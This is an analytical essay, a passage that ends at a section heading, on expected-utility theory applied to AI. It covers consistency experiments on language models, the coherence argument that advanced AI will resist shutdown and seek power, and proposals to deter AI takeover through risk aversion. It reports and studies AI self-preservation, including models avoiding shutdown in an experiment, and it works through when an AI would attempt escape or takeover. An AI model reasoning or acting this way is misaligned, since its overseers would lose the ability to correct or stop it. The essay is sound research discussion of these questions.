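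The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, though its 95% confidence interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, allows for a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 pairs in this comparison were ties. Wider gaps in utility did not reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

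If a model were maximizing expected utility, and better work raised its chance of winning, a more valuable prize would justify more effort. One reply is that a language model gives up nothing by making an effort, so it does its best for any prize. But then an appeal to make an effort could not have improved the work, unless it changed the model's idea of what the user wants. The texts did become longer, by 66 words on average for the reports on technical failures, and used a wider range of words.

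The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. If so, the quality of their work doesn't reveal their own preferences, just as an actor playing Romeo doesn't reveal his by drinking poison. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, which is some evidence against this explanation. But developers train models not to assist with harmful projects, and that training could affect the writing even if a model doesn't believe the offer.

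The forced-choice rankings still summarize the choices that produced them, which is all that revealed-preference utility is meant to do. But the experiment is evidence against the stronger view that the rankings describe goals a model pursues across different tasks. The evidence is stronger for writing quality than for decisions about what to do. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of cost.

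*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, rather than from their answers to questions about outcomes. A model may, for example, have to trade off false alarms against missed cases. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

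### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models a more controlled task. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with a single letter, "A" or "B". A language model chooses its next word according to a random utility model, so the researchers could read the utilities of the two answers directly from the scores that the seven open models gave the letters. For the five proprietary models, they relied mostly on repeated choices.

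They checked six properties and scored each from 0 to 1. The table shows the range across the 12 models.

| Property | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers higher return with lower risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preferences pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choices form no cycles | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 | 1.00 |
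| Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse third is added | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Buchanan and Foster call the fourth property completeness, but it shows only that a model follows the format.

The models did worst on the last two properties. GPT-4o scored 0.009 when both portfolios were identical, which corresponds to answering with the same letter more than 99% of the time. It scored 0.30 when the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which corresponds to a more than fivefold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

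This position bias decides only close choices. The researchers showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs built to be equally attractive. The models' preference rankings were therefore fairly stable, but the preference strengths we would infer from their choice rates were not. Their choices support an ordinal utility function better than the numerical scale that random utility models derive from noise.

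Wording can also change the estimated attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe each portfolio's utility as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with values of β that differed by a factor of nearly four. Yet for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the standard wording and 0.00015 when the same information came in a compact layout.

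With the first value of β, a risky portfolio with μ = 10 and σ = 30 has a utility of about 0.9, and a safer one with μ = 6 and σ = 10 has a utility of about 4.8, so the safer portfolio is better. The second value raises the utilities to about 9.8 and 6.0, which makes the risky portfolio better. This model's choices are so noisy that it would lean only slightly either way, but an economist who fitted its utility function would reach opposite conclusions from the two layouts. Not all larger models were this sensitive. For Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

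Asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the position bias in all of them and reversed its direction in one. The average bias would lead Llama 3.1 8B to pick the first of two equally good portfolios about 54% of the time without an explanation and 93% of the time with one. But Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning helped, as did *Sparks of Rationality*, so its effect may depend on the model and the kind of inconsistency tested.

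### Budgets and training for consistency

Models have done better on GARP. Andrews describes *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and a high score doesn't require a sophisticated ranking. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would satisfy GARP, because those choices maximize the product of the two quantities. In another study that Andrews cites, giving models a role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

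Andrews proposes using such tests to train models as well as evaluate them. A developer would generate budget problems, calculate the model's efficiency index, and penalize it by the amount the index falls short of 1. No human has to say which answers are right. The index can miss violations that involve exact ties, but Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability one, provided the model always spends its whole budget. A developer could also word the same problem in several ways and penalize the model if its choices depend on the wording.

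A similar penalty applies to probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone can sell it a bet on each and profit whatever the weather. If each winning bet pays 50 cents, the sure profit is five cents. Andrews suggests a third penalty based on Echenique and Saito's condition for Savage's theory, and notes that nobody appears to have run that test on a language model. None of the penalties specifies what a model should value, so a model could avoid them all while pursuing a terrible objective.

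Aguiar and Kashaev's forecasting model learned to predict what people would buy by training on artificial buyers who satisfied GARP. The model is sometimes cited as support for this kind of training, but its success doesn't show that a language model trained the same way would make consistent choices itself.

Buchanan and Foster provide more direct evidence. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios according to a specified utility function, with β set to 0.0001 in one copy and 0.0045 in the other. On portfolios not seen in training, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies also treated identical portfolios almost perfectly alike. Other kinds of consistency did not always improve. In the more risk-averse copy, 5 of 120 triples formed cycles, a higher rate than before training, and adding a worse third portfolio affected its choices more than it had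 affected the original model's.

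## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Developers can train language models to choose more consistently, but some writers on AI risk expect capable systems to become consistent even without such training. Their argument, known as the coherence argument, is that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, and that advanced AI will avoid such losses.

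### From losses to expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a 2007 talk (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He noted that von Neumann and Savage started from axioms they thought a rational agent should accept, but he found it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated origin would obey any particular axioms. He thought it more convincing to show what an agent loses by breaking them, so he looked for "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

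One of Omohundro's examples is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only in places full of such bumpers. A system that can rewrite itself could look for its weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them. Omohundro therefore expected the economists' theory to describe AI better than it describes people.

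Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument further in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy "dominated" if another available strategy does strictly better by the agent's own standards. We can use this term to state the argument in five steps.

1. If no utility function and probabilities make an agent an expected-utility maximizer, it will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
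2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer.
4. Under almost any utility function, an agent can expect to do better if it keeps running, keeps the same utility function and gains resources.
5. So advanced AI will tend to resist shutdown, protect its utility function and acquire resources, unless its designers prevent this.

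The last two steps come from Omohundro. His example in a second talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it would act to stop anyone from switching it off.

Yudkowsky's essay ends with a weaker form of step 3. He recommends assuming by default that a powerful AI would look like an expected-utility maximizer to people who could not catch it making mistakes. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans may be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies.

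### Money pumps

The usual evidence for step 1 is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with what it had at the start but with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only a little money. But she prefers C to A because it pays much more. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange.

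1. She exchanges A for C and pays $20.
2. She exchanges C for B and pays $20.
3. She exchanges B for A and pays $20.

She has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

This pump fails if she knows about all three offers in advance. She can work out that if she traded C for B, she would then pay to get A back, leaving her with A and $60 less. She would rather have C and $20 less, which she also prefers to keeping A, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

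Gustafsson's version works even if the agent looks ahead. The dean announces three offers and stops dealing as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps A and pays $20 | She will end up with B |
| Second | She gets B | She will end up with C |
| Third | She gets C | She keeps A |

She reasons backwards from the third offer. She would accept it because she prefers C to A, so refusing the second offer would get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer, and refusing the first would get her B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for A, a contract she could have kept by refusing every offer.

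Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's choices to build a money pump against violations of independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a switch will determine whether she gets the sure million or the 90% chance of $5 million.

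The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch and get a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the sure million again and pays another penny to move the switch back. However the coin lands, she has less than if she had left the switch alone. Here too, she would avoid the loss if she had foresight, because she would not pay the first penny if she knew she would move the switch back. Gustafsson argues that better-designed pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence even for agents with foresight. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

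Yudkowsky also tries to derive numerical values without lotteries. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent who wastes nothing must act as if each fruit had a consistent value relative to the others.

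But these relative values are marginal rates of substitution, which require only an ordinal ranking. An agent that ranks bundles by the number of apples times the number of oranges would refuse Alice's first trade, because it would be left with no apples. The number of apples it would give for an orange still depends on how many of each it has. Avoiding Alice's loss therefore doesn't require a cardinal scale.

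Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not theorems. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes step 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems show that preferences meeting certain axioms have an expected-utility representation, but neither has a premise about losses or exploitation. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an explanation by the argument's supporters, distinguishes results about dominated strategies from results that only match consistent decisions to a mathematical structure.

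De Finetti's kind of argument does concern losses, since it is about bets that are certain to lose money. But Thornley points out that it constrains only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

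Thornley also finds that Omohundro's derivation mistakenly treats any preferences without cycles as a complete ranking. The parent who could not rank the beach and the mountains is a counterexample, because her preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle.

The argument must therefore rely on money pumps, and completeness matters most because Gustafsson assumes it in his pumps for the other axioms. To see how the pump for completeness works, suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and a dollar. It has a preferential gap between a wedding album and the egg, whether or not the dollar comes with the egg.

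1. The agent can exchange the egg and the dollar for the album. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. It can then exchange the album for the egg alone. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

If it accepts both offers, it loses a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to accept either one, whereas the academic's preferences led her to pay the dean.

Thornley proposes that an agent avoid the loss by never taking an option it ranks below one it has turned down. The agent turned down the egg with the dollar, so it must now refuse the egg alone. He proves that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

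1. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z.
2. It saw this choice coming, so it would not have turned down X if it ranked both Y and Z below X.
3. Suppose the rule forbids Y, because Y ranks below X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
4. But then Z would rank below Y, and Y below X. Both would rank below X, which contradicts step 2.

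An agent with preferential gaps can therefore avoid every money pump of this kind. No utility function represents preferences with gaps, so such an agent is not an expected-utility maximizer.

### Replies to Thornley

In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since every theorem has assumptions. The critic gave the simple example of an agent that can name the amount it would pay, or would have to receive, to move from any situation to any other, and for which no round trip costs money overall. If this agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A.

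Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is far from establishing expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent can put a price on every move. The two agreed on most of the substance, but the critic thought it a more serious omission that no coherence argument shows an AI will have goals at all.

Gustafsson's defence of completeness is more ambitious. He accepts that the pump with the album is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up merely swapping one item for another. But an agent that takes both exchanges has still paid for something it could have kept for free, which he considers irrational. He argues that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if the agent's preferences, its beliefs or one of the choices is irrational. If neither the exchanges nor the agent's beliefs are irrational, its preferences must be.

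He also rejects rules like Thornley's. He thinks the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so having turned them down should not matter. Samuelson accepted independence because he similarly thought that outcomes that did not happen should not affect the value of the one that did.

The money-pump argument is a serious argument about rationality but a weak basis for predicting what AI will do. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that money pumps are likely to occur. An AI that avoids being pumped by remembering what it turned down will keep its money whether or not its rule is rational. Training that penalizes losses will not remove a rule that prevents them.

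A better reply to Thornley concerns how long the agent remembers. If it forgets everything after each deal, someone could take its dollar by offering the two exchanges on different days. Thornley would blame the agent's lack of foresight, not its preferences, but the agent would still have lost the dollar. If it never forgets, it will always refuse to exchange the album for the egg, as if it ranked the album higher. As it turns down more options, its choices may come to resemble those of an agent with complete preferences.

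### The creature that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which would apply even if step 3 were true. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains it with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If we give the creature a utility function that equals 1 when it makes exactly the movements it does make in each situation, and 0 otherwise, it maximizes expected utility perfectly.

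We can find a utility function that fits any behaviour, including apparent money pumps. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but she may have wanted a few days in Paris. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, we cannot predict anything it will do, including whether it will be dangerous. The same difficulty arose with Maurice's holidays, where describing the options more finely could remove any inconsistency.

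Grace replies that an agent's behaviour may fit some utility function while its actual preferences conflict. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes she cannot attend. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly these purchases. But if the assistant actually prefers its user to have a gym membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

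Grace thinks such changes would usually make an agent better at pursuing what it already cares about. Suppose an AI is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red ball at any rate from 10 to 15 blue balls. Pressure to be consistent is more likely to make it settle on a rate of 12 than to make it want one peculiar sequence of trades. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy.

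This reply depends on the view that preferences are states of mind, or at least mechanisms separate from the choices they produce. Grace defends that view with an example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and we would expect them to drive off once they resolve it. If preferences were only patterns in observed choices, the assistant would have no hidden conflict to correct.

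The reply also replaces a logical claim with one about probabilities, and Grace doesn't say how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which the pressure could change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be big enough to deserve its attention, and the agent must regard the loss as a reason to change. Developers could also change the agent's preferences, but they would be trying to match them to their own, and consistency might be only a by-product.

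### Whether avoiding every loss is worth the cost

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales (2023) accepts Shah's point and adds objections to steps 1 and 2. Like Gustafsson, he finds no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, for a better prize. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a 1% risk or even a 0.001% risk. The agent gets some protection for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss, though it may seem excessive. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might behave this way on purpose.

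Bales objects to step 2 because successful organizations can have cyclic preferences. If three directors rank three plans the way the flat-hunter's criteria ranked the flats, a majority will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards vote by majority. Bales infers that either the cycles do little harm in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

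He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone runs it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and having the right things to trade. Consistent preferences also provide little protection against ordinary exploitation. A fraudster can deceive a perfect expected-utility maximizer, and a better-informed investor can profit at its expense. Developers might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies. Full consistency may also be impossible to compute for an agent with a detailed picture of the world.

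Bales describes a case in which an AI would have a reason not to make its successor consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could train a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would be willing to pay to get A rather than C. The original AI prefers C, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome.

He also suggests that intelligence might make agents less consistent, because a more detailed view of the world creates more opportunities for preferences to conflict. He cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. But in experiments, monkeys violated independence and made risky choices much like people's, which gives some reason to doubt this comparison.

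Bales keeps a weaker version of the argument, that training will probably push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, and it is compatible with Thornley's objection, since an agent can approximate an expected-utility maximizer in most situations and still have preferential gaps. But Bales thinks that to predict anything from this, we also need to know what kinds of utility function AI systems are likely to have.

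### Where the meaning of "utility" changes

Steps 1 to 3, if they succeed, show that some utility function fits what an advanced AI chooses. The function summarises the AI's behaviour, as in revealed-preference theory, although here the choices include lotteries. Steps 4 and 5 treat the function as a goal that leads the AI to act. To support predictions about shutdown and resources, the function must meet four further conditions.

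1. It assigns utility to states of the world, such as the number of chess games won, and not just to the AI's own movements.
2. It stays the same over time and from one context to another.
3. It guides the AI in situations unlike any it has met before.
4. It is a vNM utility function, because resisting shutdown is a gamble.

The last condition matters because an agent can't decide which risks to take from a ranking alone. Suppose a successful escape from shutdown has a utility of 1 for an AI, accepting shutdown has 0.4, and a failed escape has 0. The AI should try to escape only if its chance of success is above 40%.

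The chess robot shows why the other conditions do not follow from avoiding losses. One utility function counts all the games the robot will ever win. Another ranks only the moves available in the current position, by how likely each is to win the current game. Both could fit every move the robot has made, and neither exposes it to a money pump at the chessboard. But only the first gives the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off, because the second ranks only chess moves.

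Omohundro gives a reason to expect an explicit utility function. A system that can modify itself will want its later versions to serve its present goals, so it has reason to state those goals clearly and protect them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, identifies a key assumption that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. His reasoning is plausible for a system that already cares about the long-term results of its actions, like the robot that counts future wins, but it doesn't show that a system will come to care about them.

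### What training might produce

Whether AI systems acquire goals of this kind depends largely on how developers train them. Bales notes that current methods improve a system's performance in a training environment, so it may come to resemble an expected-utility maximizer mainly in situations like those in its training. This does not meet the third condition, because a system's first real chance to avoid shutdown may be unlike anything in its training.

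He suggests two ways to learn what utility functions such systems might have. If advanced AI descends recognizably from current techniques, researchers can study those techniques. They could also argue that AI systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because these are easier to compute with. But simplicity alone would not determine the chess robot's utility function, because winning the current game and winning as many games as possible over all time are both simple goals.

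If training with rewards led a model to value reward itself, whatever the task, its preferences would be stable across situations, which the coherence argument does not establish. That stability would come from training, not from inconsistent agents losing money. The model could still have preferential gaps between outcomes that never affected its reward.

A model that seeks reward might gather resources and resist shutdown, as Omohundro feared, if its goal covers all the reward it could ever receive. It would then have much the same reasons to do so as a chess robot whose goal covers every future game. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task has little reason to gather resources for later or to prevent a shutdown after the task ends.

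## What other AI risk and alignment arguments assume about utility

The coherence argument is meant to show that advanced AI will have a utility function. Other arguments assume a utility function and are about what an AI with one would do, or how people could give it a good one. "Utility" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, and one proposal for safer AI relies on preferences that no utility function can represent.

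### Seeking power

An AI with almost any goal can achieve more if it has more options, and shutting down leaves it with none. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, posted in 2019 and published in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and show that, in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

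Suppose an AI can either shut down or enter a room from which it can reach any one of three final states. There are 24 ways to rank these four endings without ties. Shutdown comes first in six of the rankings, and the AI will avoid it under the other 18. Swapping shutdown with any other ending in one of the six produces a ranking under which the AI enters the room, so each of the six has three such counterparts. Turner and colleagues' proofs use similar swaps. If the room led to 99 final states, the AI would accept shutdown under only one ranking in 100.

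Ordinal utility is enough here because the AI knows where each action leads and cares only about where it ends up. If entering the room might fail, the AI needs a vNM utility function to decide whether the risk is worth taking, as in the earlier example of an AI that tries to escape only if its chance of success is above 40%.

The theorems also require more than a ranking of states, because the agents in them add up rewards over time. Suppose an agent can either stay in a state worth 2 per step or alternate between states worth 3 and 0. Staying is better, since alternating averages 1.5. Raising the 3 to 5 leaves the states in the same order, but alternating now averages 2.5 and is better.

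Later work extended the theorems and found exceptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covering a broad class of decision-makers that can be directed toward different goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which the move that brings more power is usually not the best one. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a best reward of 3/4 after one move and 2/3 after another. The first move brings more power, but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the others.

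Turner has also cautioned that trained systems do not generally optimize the reward used to train them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address part of this problem. They assume that an agent learns a reward function consistent with its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. They put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or reach states to which it can keep returning. If the agent cares enough about the future, then for any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states gives an equally likely function that doesn't. With many such states, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

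Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. For example, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one and could do many bad things with it. The number of bad options has little effect on what she does, because she has learned something general about stealing from experience.

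Thorstad (2026) raises a second objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. By that reasoning, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states.

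This is a strong objection to treating a share of reward functions as a probability. As with Maurice's holidays, the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and the theorems don't specify which divisions matter to the agent. The mathematics still shows that designers can't rely on a randomly chosen goal to make an agent accept shutdown.

Thorstad adds that people find money useful for many purposes, but most would not rob a bank, because they also care about other things. A prediction that AI will disempower humanity therefore requires a claim about how the AI ranks whole outcomes, including what happens to people. He thinks advanced AI will probably learn enough about morality to rank disempowerment low. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But that is a stated preference, and models' stated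 preferences often predict their behaviour poorly.

Behaviour can also be consistent with more than one preference. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Either a preference for staying on or a preference for finishing an assigned task would explain the first result.

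### Gambling on takeover

Suppose an AI can either cooperate with people and get a tenth of the world's computing power for certain, or attempt a takeover that has a 30% chance of getting all of it and otherwise gets nothing. If the AI's utility equals its share, the takeover has an expected utility of 0.3 and cooperation has 0.1, so it attempts the takeover. If its utility is the square root of its share, the takeover's expected utility is still 0.3, but cooperation's is √0.1, or about 0.32, so it cooperates.

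Both utility functions rank a larger share above a smaller one, so we can't infer whether an AI will rebel just from the claim that it wants as many resources as possible. We also need its vNM utility, but not how strongly it wants anything. An AI that, like Clara, gets less and less satisfaction from extra resources makes the same choice as one that, like David, simply dislikes risk.

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power, so that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. If an AI's utility is linear in resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. *Making deals with early schemers* raises the same problem, that powerful AIs whose preferences are sensitive to scale would ignore a modest offer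 and try to take over.

Thornley and MacAskill's example of a risk-averse AI has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

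0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

and an offer of $394 is enough. If it thought the chance of payment was 60%, $180 would be enough. If success seemed more likely than payment, no offer would work, so the proposal doesn't protect against an AI that is nearly certain it would win.

Another advantage of this function is that the AI's choices don't depend on how much it already owns, as they can with square-root utility. If the AI in the first example already had computing power equal to the whole amount at stake, and would keep it after a failed takeover, the sure tenth would give it a utility of √1.1, or about 1.05. The gamble would give it 0.3 × √2 + 0.7, or about 1.12, so it would now rebel.

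Too much risk aversion causes other problems. An extremely cautious AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of $394. But there is a wide range between too much risk aversion and too little. If we replace 0.01 in the formula with 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral over sums of about $1,000, and an offer of $3.94 million is still enough to prevent the rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill don't expect real systems to follow any such formula exactly. They think a general tendency to prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely huge one would be enough, so the proposal can work for an AI that violates some of the vNM axioms.

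Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether training can produce this tendency in two Qwen and two Gemma language models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula, and trained each model to answer as it would if given the description. They aimed for moderate risk aversion, where a model takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100, but takes a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

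The researchers then changed the format of the questions, for example by putting the decision inside a longer piece of work. On these questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time on average, while models trained on the format of the original test did so 46–57% of the time. For the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more.

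The models answered questions about imaginary bank accounts, so their answers are weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do with a real chance to take over. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its two authors said he was not confident that risk aversion would carry over to situations very unlike training if an AI were badly misaligned. But he thought this was likely enough to make risk aversion worth pursuing as one defence among several.

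### Inferring values from behaviour

Instead of writing down a utility function, developers could have an AI learn one by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose an option c with a probability proportional to

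e^(β × expected utility of c).

This is Luce's rule with an added number, β, for how reliably a person picks what is best for her.

Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under this formula, β multiplied by the utility gap between tea and coffee must be about 1, but many combinations of β and the gap give that product.

| Utility of tea minus utility of coffee | β | Interpretation |
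|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers tea and chooses fairly reliably |
| 10 | 0.1 | The gap is ten times as large, but she chooses much less reliably |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less |

The first two rows differ only because choice rates measure utility gaps in units of noise. The third row reverses her values, so an AI that accepted it would bring her coffee.

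We can't exclude the third row by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Whenever we can describe someone as maximizing a utility function, we can also reverse the function's sign and say that she minimizes it. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated.

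The result shows that to learn what people value, an AI needs some assumption about how values lead to choices, beyond favoring simpler explanations. It doesn't show that such learning is impossible. Assuming that people don't systematically seek what they dislike would rule out the third row, and most of us assume this about each other. Subtler mistakes are harder to identify. For example, we can't tell from Allais's pair of choices which one was a mistake, if either was.

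Revealed-preference theory avoids this difficulty because its utility functions only summarize choices. An AI can use them to predict what people will buy without knowing which choices are mistakes. But to help people get what they really want, it has to separate their values from their errors, so it needs preferences in the mentalist sense. It also needs a cardinal scale, because its actions will have uncertain results.

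Researchers have tried adding known biases to the model of human choice, but they may leave out important ones. They have also tried to learn the biases together with the preferences, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people use their limited time and mental capacity well. This assumption restricts which errors a program may attribute to people, but it could lead to wrong inferences about errors with other causes.

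Their wider criticism is of what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which combines four ideas:

1. Human behaviour approximately maximizes a utility function.
2. Rational agents, including AI systems, maximize expected utility.
3. Aligning an AI with one person means having it satisfy her preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means having it satisfy their combined preferences.

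"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" disputes four claims. The first is that human behavior can be modeled as approximately maximizing a utility function. The paper objects that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, some of which may have no common scale, so a utility function would have to rank options that the person herself can't compare. The second claim is that rational agents maximize expected utility, and the paper's objections to it resemble Thornley's and Bales's replies to the coherence argument. The third is that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences. The paper argues that these change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear which ones the AI should satisfy. The fourth is that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences, which raises the same difficulties as adding utilities across people.

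Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with standards that suit its role, such as being a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on those standards. This avoids the assumption that every value fits on one scale, but the standards for a good assistant can still conflict, and the AI must then give one of them priority.

Some developers already describe the behaviour and values they want in prose, without a utility function. Examples are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's revised Model Spec, published in October 2026.

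### Giving up completeness to allow shutdown

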